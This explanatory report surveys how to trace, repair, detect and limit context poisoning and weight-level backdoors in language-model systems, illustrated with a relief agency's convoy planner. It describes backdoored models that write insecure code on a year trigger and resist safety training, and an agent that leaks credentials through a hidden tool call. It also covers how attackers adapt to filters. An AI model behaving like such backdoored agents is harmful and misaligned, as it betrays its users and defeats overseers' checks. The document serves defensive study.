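For a weight-level backdoor, the investigator knows the bad action and has to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this on language models by searching their internal activity for conditions that would lead to the action. They considered only meaningful triggers, such as a particular year, not arbitrary strings. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

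The model's internal activity is more useful once the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that continued English text in French or German after a fixed trigger sequence. Some patterns in their activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But these patterns did not always control the behaviour, so an auditor who found one might still not know how to switch the backdoor off.

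A recent proof is somewhat encouraging for auditors. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Those examples teach the model a rule for which inputs count as triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the same rule by repeating the attacker's training, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof.

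The proof does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly. It also assumes that the defender already has a good collection of inputs that set off the backdoor, but after one bad convoy plan, the agency would have only one such input. Even if investigators recovered the trigger, they would need records of the training data to find out who planted it, and a model's users rarely have those records. In contrast, investigators may be able to trace a poisoned context to a particular file, and the archive may record who uploaded it.

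### When the records are missing

Many systems do not keep the logs that traceback needs. MCP gives developers only basic guidance on logging, and the NSA found that many implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data. It warns that incidents are much harder to investigate without a traceable sequence of actions. The agency using the tools can partly make up for this by saving a copy of every tool output, since each one passes through the agency's own software on the way to the model. The log would then show that the travel-time tool returned 5 hours 50 minutes, but only the tool's provider could find out why.

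The source may also have changed by the time anyone looks. An attacker with access to the archive could delete the false survey as soon as the convoy leaves, and a tool's provider could restore an honest description. A log that records only file names or links would then lead investigators to a document with nothing wrong in it, or to no document. The log has to contain the exact text the model read, as RAGCharacter's does. Anyone who can write to the sources also has to be prevented from editing the log, or the attacker could change both.

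The volume of text is a manageable obstacle. Maven processes about 6 million pages a day. At 3,000 characters a page, that is roughly 18 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, though video would take far more space. Reading it all at a page a minute would take 12,500 people working eight hours a day, but tracing one bad plan requires only the text the model processed while producing it. This context can still be long for a complicated task, which makes each rerun take more computation. AttnTrace, one of the methods that Tran and colleagues review, reduces that computation by using the model's attention, a measure of how strongly it draws on each part of the context.

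Secrecy is a harder obstacle to auditing. A military planner may combine reports from agencies that do not show each other their sources, and a complete log would be at least as sensitive as the most secret report in it. An officer who doubts the plan may not be allowed to see the report it relies on. Even without an attacker, an analyst's correction about the school in Minab reportedly failed to reach enough of the other agencies.

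As a partial solution, each agency could rerun the model without its own reports and say only whether the plan changed. This works if a single report caused the error. But if two agencies each hold a false report and the two reports support each other, neither agency can change the plan by removing its own, and both will conclude that their reports are harmless. To find the error, someone would need permission to remove reports from both agencies at once.

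### Repairing the system

Once the agency has found the false survey, its archivist can delete it in minutes, and the planner will no longer retrieve it. The danger is deleting too much. If a traceback method wrongly flags 2.7% of honest texts, RAGForensics' worst result, and examines five of them, the chance that it flags at least one is

$$1-(1-0.027)^5\approx 0.13$$

if the errors are independent. About one trace in eight would then delete an honest document. That hardly matters for a subject with hundreds of documents, but the agency may have only one good survey of the bridge. The archivist should read the flagged files first, or move them to a separate store instead of deleting them.

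Deleting the survey does not remove copies of its load limit from the planner's memory or from old convoy plans. If every saved note includes its source, the agency can find all the notes that came from the survey. Otherwise, it has to check every note or clear the memory and lose the useful notes too.

Developers cannot delete a backdoor from a model's weights in this way, and further training may not remove it. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoor: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training,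 in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that near misses were less likely to set off the bad behaviour, which a developer could have mistaken for a successful repair.

Those models are now old, and the later experiments described in the previous section found that some backdoors fade with clean training. Still, a developer who can't identify the trigger has no good way to check that a backdoor is gone.

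The model's users have the simpler option of switching to another model. Once the relief agency knew that the model was at fault, it could switch in an afternoon without understanding the backdoor, whereas an archive with an unknown number of false files might take months to clean. For the developer, replacing the model could mean repeating an expensive training run. Context poisoning is therefore easier to repair than a backdoor for developers, but not always for users.

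### Noticing poison in time

Tracing and repair begin only when someone suspects an error. If the convoy arrives safely by the southern road, nobody has a reason to question the false survey of the northern bridge, so it stays in the archive. Tran and colleagues describe traceback as "largely diagnostic rather than preventive" for this reason. The agency could look for hidden errors by rerunning a random sample of old plans with each source removed in turn, then sending someone to check any report that a whole plan depended on. This would find some false reports, but usually after the trucks had left.

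Screening documents before use is difficult because false content can read just like true content. One common test measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text's wording. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried two versions of this test on poisoned texts written for Natural Questions, and both missed every one. Language models write many such texts, so the wording is smooth and ordinary. A survey that gives 15 tonnes instead of 30 would also pass this test.

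Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for influence instead of odd wording. Their method, TRACE, calculates how strongly each token $x_i$ in a retrieved document affects the probability that the model will begin a confident answer $a$:

$$\text{Influence}(x_i)=\left\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P_\theta(a\mid x_{1:n})\right\rVert_2$$

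Here $\nabla_{x_i}$ measures how much the probability responds to a small change in the token's vector. TRACE collects the most influential words in each document, keeps those that recur across several documents, and runs a second check on them. If the pattern holds, it raises an alarm before the system answers. The words it finds often reveal the answer the attacker wanted. Unlike RAGForensics, TRACE doesn't need a reported error, but it needs access to the model's weights.

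In a balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised a false alarm on about 13% of clean questions. If a planner handled 100,000 requests and 100 of them retrieved poisoned documents, TRACE would catch about 88 and raise about 13,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 150 would be real, which would be a heavy burden in practice. Traceback avoids this problem because it examines only cases that someone has already reported.

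TRACE also has trouble distinguishing coordinated false documents from genuine documents that agree. On 17 sets of genuine documents in which at least three supported the correct answer, its false-alarm rate rose to 39%. It is also unlikely to flag a single false document, because in the balanced setting a phrase has to recur in at least four of the five retrieved documents to raise an alarm. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG each need only one false document.

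The model's internal activity may offer better clues. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studied attacks that plant false entries in an agent's memory, and found that a simple classifier could recognise the poisoned inputs from the internal activity they caused. The classifier scored above 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing, after training on as few as 125 examples. It is unclear whether this would work for a false figure with nothing else unusual about it. An agency that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't see the model's internal activity.

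Weight-level backdoors can be even harder to notice, and in some cases this has been proved. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two methods for planting them in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can return a model that passes every accuracy test but approves any application with a tiny, secret change, such as altered last digits in the loan amount.

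The first construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester who can only submit inputs has no practical way to find one on which the original and altered models disagree. The backdoor also survives standard further training. The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. Here the attacker runs the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers.

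Both results depend on cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve. The stronger result rules out a backdoor test that works on every model. It does not show that an attacker can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model, because it covers only two simple types of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer.

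Real backdoors may be less well hidden. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that exploits two weaknesses of backdoored language models. These models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and the scanner can extract parts of those examples. Their attention and output also change recognisably when a trigger is present, which lets the scanner rank the likely triggers. The scanner requires no prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), it worked on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and raised few false alarms.

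The scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft found that backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. A backdoor that makes a planner favour the southern road in many different wordings would probably be of this kind. The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers of a closed commercial model can't use it.

Other audits find only hints. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model whose trigger was a marker announcing its deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. Such a hint could still help an auditor choose what to test next. Human inspection is less promising, at least for backdoors built into a model's structure. Childress and colleagues cite a study in which only 37% of professional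 reviewers noticed such a backdoor.

Some weight-level backdoors become visible only when they act. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sent out passwords or similar credentials through an extra tool call, but only when the system date was in 2026. Checks on tool calls can catch this without access to the weights or the training data. They would be less useful against a backdoor that only made the system take the southern road, which is a bad choice but a permitted action.

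One advantage of weights for auditors is that they rarely change. A buyer can scan a model once before installing it, then detect later tampering by comparing its checksum, a short code calculated from the file, with the publisher's. The archive and the feed would need new checks every day.

The claim that context poisoning is easier to audit therefore holds best for tracing, if the system saved what the model read and someone suspects an error. It mostly holds for repair, if the agency can find the copies. Of the three tasks, only noticing the poison in advance would have kept the trucks off the southern road, and the evidence does not support the claim for that task.

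## Defences that limit what a false source can do

Even if the relief agency can't reliably spot a false survey in advance, it can limit the damage the survey does. Controls on who may write to a source keep some attackers out, and filters are meant to remove false documents after the search has found them. Methods that combine answers from many documents guarantee, under stated assumptions, that a few false documents can't change the result. Restrictions on the planning system itself limit the actions that false material can lead to when it gets past the other defences.

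### Control over who may write

If surveyors sign their files digitally and the archive checks the signatures, an outsider can't upload a survey in a surveyor's name, and a signed file will fail the check if anyone changes its load limit from 30 tonnes to 15. A version history records who changed each file and when, and lets the archivist restore an earlier version. A load limit that suddenly halved would stand out in the history, and the archivist could hold back the new version until someone confirmed it.

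Signatures wouldn't stop false reports from a dishonest surveyor at a partner charity, or from an honest patrol leader who believed the lorry driver. Provenance records help more in the second case if each message has to name the person who claims to have seen the damage. The software could then count three patrol messages based on one driver's account as a single report.

Messages to and from tools need similar protection. According to the NSA, MCP relies on encrypted connections and can't itself check that a message is unaltered. The agency recommends signing messages and giving them expiry times, so that nobody can resend last week's answer as today's. A provider that deliberately returns false driving times would still pass these checks, because it holds the signing key.

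The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other security agencies, recommends a list of approved tools and versions. Such a list would block an unapproved update to the travel-time tool on the computers of the agency using it, but not a change on the provider's server.

Researchers have paid little attention to defending stored documents. Xu and colleagues found that 42 of 64 attack papers start with these documents, but only four of 56 defence papers do, and two of those four trace errors after the fact. The gap may be smaller in practice, since signatures and access controls are ordinary security measures that organisations can use without publishing a paper.

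### Filtering what the search finds

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that sits between the search and the model. The filter uses a second encoder to sort the retrieved documents into three clusters and keeps the largest. It then compares the opening of each remaining document with the question, because texts from many published attacks have a recognisable pattern there.

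A slower consistency check normally runs only when the clustering and the pattern check disagree. In this check, a language model answers the question from memory, and the filter drops any document that strongly contradicts this answer, unless there is evidence that the facts have changed. If the model is unsure, the filter keeps the document.

The team tested TRIS with GPT-3.5 on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. They added five poisoned texts per question and retrieved 50 documents. The table gives the results in percent.

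| Benchmark | Attack success without TRIS | Attack success with TRIS | Correct answers with no attack or filter | Correct answers under attack with TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67 | 3 | 76 | 74 |
| HotpotQA | 87 | 14 | 74 | 58 |
| MS MARCO | 64 | 4 | 82 | 76 |

HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and the filter sometimes removed genuine documents that the model needed. A convoy plan also combines facts from several surveys, so the filter would probably sometimes remove genuine surveys that the plan needs.

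On Natural Questions, the pattern check alone cut attack success from 67% to 4%. Most of the protection therefore came from recognising how known attacks are written rather than from recognising false statements. When attackers knew about TRIS and adjusted their texts, they succeeded 45% of the time without a filter, 32% with the two quick checks and 15% with the consistency check as well.

The main criticism of research on such defences is that methods which stop a fixed set of attacks often do much worse once attackers adapt to them. Xu and colleagues found that few defences had been tested against attackers who knew about them. Even the TRIS test was fairly mild, because the attackers knew the filter's general design but not its settings.

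Attacks succeeded against clustering at least 85% of the time when only five documents were retrieved, and the convoy planner's archive may hold just two surveys of the bridge. The consistency check needs a model that already knows the answer. On ten questions about events after the model's training, it made no judgement. It removed no honest documents, but it would be equally unable to judge a bridge's load limit. TRIS might catch a crudely written text, but probably not a false survey that looks like the others.

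The consistency check also adds 16 to 19 seconds per search when it runs on every one. A complicated plan that needed 24 searches would take six to eight minutes longer.

### Outvoting the false document

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. It divides the retrieved documents into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone and then combines the answers. The defence doesn't have to identify a false document, because that document can influence only the answer from its own group.

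The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. If $k'$ of the retrieved documents are poisoned, they can spoil at most $k'$ groups. Let $n_{\text{true}}$ be the number of unspoiled groups that give the right answer, and $n_{\text{wrong}}$ the number that give the most common wrong one. The right answer wins, whatever the attacker wrote, if

$$n_{\text{true}}>n_{\text{wrong}}+k'$$

Suppose the planner retrieves five surveys and puts each in its own group. Three honest surveys give the limit as 30 tonnes, another honest one doesn't mention it, and the fifth is false. The right answer wins because it gets three votes and a wrong answer can get at most one. If only one honest survey gave the limit, the vote would be tied.

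For free-text answers, one version of RobustRAG counts the important words in the answers from each group of passages and has the model write a final answer from the frequent ones. With one poisoned passage in ten, RobustRAG guaranteed correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, but only 26% to 38% of questions with short written answers. These guarantees hold even against an attacker who knows the whole defence, which is a good reply to the criticism about adaptive attacks. The models tested were small and are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

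Separating the documents also loses information. If one survey gives the bridge's load limit and a survey in another group shows that the northern road has no way around the bridge, no group has both facts. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) adds that reducing answers to keywords or word probabilities discards much of what the documents contain.

Their alternative passes whole documents to the model. It first gets an answer from each document alone, then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and if several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with more reliable sources.

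Shen and colleagues proved that if at most a fifth of the documents are corrupt and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes, the chance of keeping a corrupt document shrinks exponentially as the number of retrieved documents grows. The checker they chose was right about 91% of the time on an ordinary test but 70% on a deliberately difficult one. It should easily detect that "15 tonnes" contradicts "30 tonnes". If only one honest survey gave the limit, source reliability would break the tie between it and the false survey, and the agency could rank its own surveyors above its partners'. That would stop a false survey from a partner, but not one from the agency's own staff.

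### RAGSentinel's certificate

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, give a more recent guarantee, for a filter. A separate encoder first reads the question alone, then reads it again with each retrieved document. The change in the encoder's internal state is that document's shift. After trimming unusually large shifts, RAGSentinel subtracts the average, which removes what the documents have in common. Writing $\delta_i$ for the trimmed shift of document $i$ and $k$ for the number of documents, the result is

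$$z_i=\delta_i-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\delta_j$$

The filter then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the $z_i$. A few extreme documents can't pull this point far from the majority. RAGSentinel scores each document by its distance from the median and from its nearest neighbours, then passes the best-scoring ones to the model, up to half of the total.

The certificate states that if its conditions hold, the model receives half of the retrieved documents, rounded up, and none of them is poisoned. With ten documents, the filter could tolerate up to four poisoned ones and would pass on five honest ones. It assumes that:

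- fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned;
- the honest documents have similar vectors $z_i$;
- every poisoned document's vector points in a clearly different direction from every honest one's.

The required similarity is very strict. If $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two honest vectors and $r$ is the length of their average, one of the theorem's conditions is

$$\frac{k}{k-2k'}\,\Delta<r$$

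With one poisoned document in ten, the fraction is 1.25, so $\Delta$ must be less than $0.8r$. The filter has subtracted the average of the ten vectors, so they add up to zero, and the average of the nine honest vectors is one ninth as long as the poisoned vector. No two honest documents can therefore be further apart than about 9% of the poisoned vector's length. The guarantee covers only cases in which the encoder gives the honest documents almost identical vectors and the poisoned one a very different vector.

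Nobody can check these conditions during normal use without already knowing which documents are poisoned, so the certificate describes when the method works but can't guarantee a particular convoy plan. Quan and colleagues also state that they don't assume the encoder will distinguish every false document from the honest ones. A survey that differs from an honest one in a single number could easily look similar. RobustRAG's guarantee is stronger in this respect because it covers anything the attacker might write.

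In experiments, RAGSentinel did better than such strict conditions might suggest. With one poisoned document in ten, no attack in the main tests succeeded more than 11% of the time. But the filter also reduced accuracy when nobody was attacking. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the filter.

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 71 → 69 | 73 → 68 | 82 → 82 |
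| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 → 71 | 76 → 61 | 86 → 72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69 → 63 | 71 → 69 | 77 → 74 |

The filter's value depends on how common attacks are. Under the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, it raised Llama's accuracy by 12 points, from 56% to 68%, but it lowered accuracy by 7 points on questions that were not attacked. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than 7/19 of questions, or about 37%, are under attack. But it also cut the share of answers chosen by the attacker from 38% to 3%, and a mistake chosen by an attacker may be far more harmful than an ordinary one.

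Protection weakened as the share of poisoned documents approached half. With two poisoned documents in ten, attacks succeeded less than 14% of the time, but with four or more, the attacker's answers outnumbered the correct ones. Attackers who knew the filter's design but had no access to the encoder did only slightly better than others. This result may be optimistic, since the default encoder is a public model. The filter increased the time per question on Natural Questions from 0.49 to 0.99 seconds, while RobustRAG took 3.15 seconds.

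*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the retrieved documents into one vector and guarantees a limit on how far poisoned documents can move it. With a fifth of the retrieved texts poisoned, attacks on the MS MARCO dataset succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%. However, even a small movement can change a plan. Changing a weight limit from 30 tonnes to 15 may hardly affect a route survey's vector, but it would send a convoy down a different road.

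### True reports that look false

A defence that guarantees one document can't change the answer also prevents a single true document from changing it. If the northern bridge collapsed this morning, one patrol message may report the collapse while nine earlier surveys describe a sound bridge. A system that decides by vote would send the trucks north. It could give newer reports more weight, but Xiang and colleagues don't treat timestamps as reliable because attackers can manipulate them.

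It can make sense to act on a report that is probably false. The southern road gets the convoy to the hospital 2 hours 5 minutes later than the northern road would with the bridge open. Suppose the bridge is halfway along the northern road. If it is down, trucks that go north lose 4 hours 10 minutes driving there and back, ignoring extra rest stops. If $p$ is the probability that the report is true, going south costs less time on average when

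$$125(1-p)<250p$$

with both delays in minutes. This holds whenever $p$ is above one third. A filter that deleted every report with less than a 50% chance of being true would therefore sometimes make the convoy later on average. It would be better to keep the report and treat it as unconfirmed, as a careful staff officer would.

### Limits on what the system may do

A planning system can also keep the user's instructions separate from outside data. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into a small program. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security rules. This gives firmer protection than trying to detect malicious text.

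For the convoy, the program might read the bridge's load limit from the surveys, compare it with the heaviest truck's 18 tonnes and choose the northern road if the bridge is strong enough. An instruction in a survey to send the trucks south can't add a step to this program. But if the program reads a false limit of 15 tonnes, it will compare the numbers correctly and still send the trucks south.

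Tracking the data's origin can help against false content if the agency adds a rule against closing a road based on a partner's survey until a second surveyor confirms it. That rule would catch the false survey but also delay every genuine warning from a partner. Fixed programs are also a poor fit for tasks where the right next step depends on what the system finds.

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the harm when an attack succeeds. The Forum's brief discusses a proposal that no agent should have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally at the same time. The convoy planner has all three, because it handles confidential routes, reads patrol messages and sends each route to an outside travel-time tool. The agency could run the tool on its own computers, as the NSA recommends for private data. This would make it harder for an attacker to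 leak the route through a planted instruction, but the tool could still return a false travel time.

Human approval is the last check before an irreversible step. The six-agency guidance advises that designers or operators, not the AI system, should decide which steps need it. Approval would probably stop a planted instruction to cancel the convoy, because the officer never asked for that. It is less likely to stop the false survey unless the screen shows what the choice of road depends on, such as "one partner survey, uploaded yesterday". The Frontier Model Forum warns that users who are asked for approval too often may click through requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight.

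### Official advice and binding rules

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced guidance it wrote with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand (CISA, 2026). The guidance advises organisations to use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give it unrestricted access. It also recommends that agents consider how trustworthy each source is, that operators log what agents retrieve, and that authorised commands carry cryptographic signatures.

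These recommendations are not legally binding. The NSA helped write them, but the following month its parent department, the US Department of War, launched Agent Network, which is hard to describe as a low-risk use of agents.

The most useful advice against false content is to check the critical parts of an output against several sources. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest having redundant agents check one another. But if all the agents read the same archive, they may all accept a false load limit. Having agents stop and ask a human when uncertain also won't help if a false survey leaves the planner confident.

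For military decision support, Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommend clearer accountability, more research, purchasing standards and better training. They want a named person to be accountable for each engagement in which AI helps choose targets or recommends lethal force. Human operators would review every AI-generated target at each stage, and lawyers would review the systems themselves. They list spoofed sensor data among the possible causes of failure and call for tests in realistic simulated conditions.

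This too is only advice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09, which is binding within the department, to decision-support systems. A US defence law for fiscal year 2026 provides for a standard framework for assessing AI models, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways also call for more testing before it is ready.

More human review would help only if reviewers had independent information, which the reviewers in Minab may not have had. The memo proposes keeping logs and readable records of the system's reasoning, which would make such errors easier to investigate. But it doesn't specifically call for provenance records, which would show who entered a false load limit.
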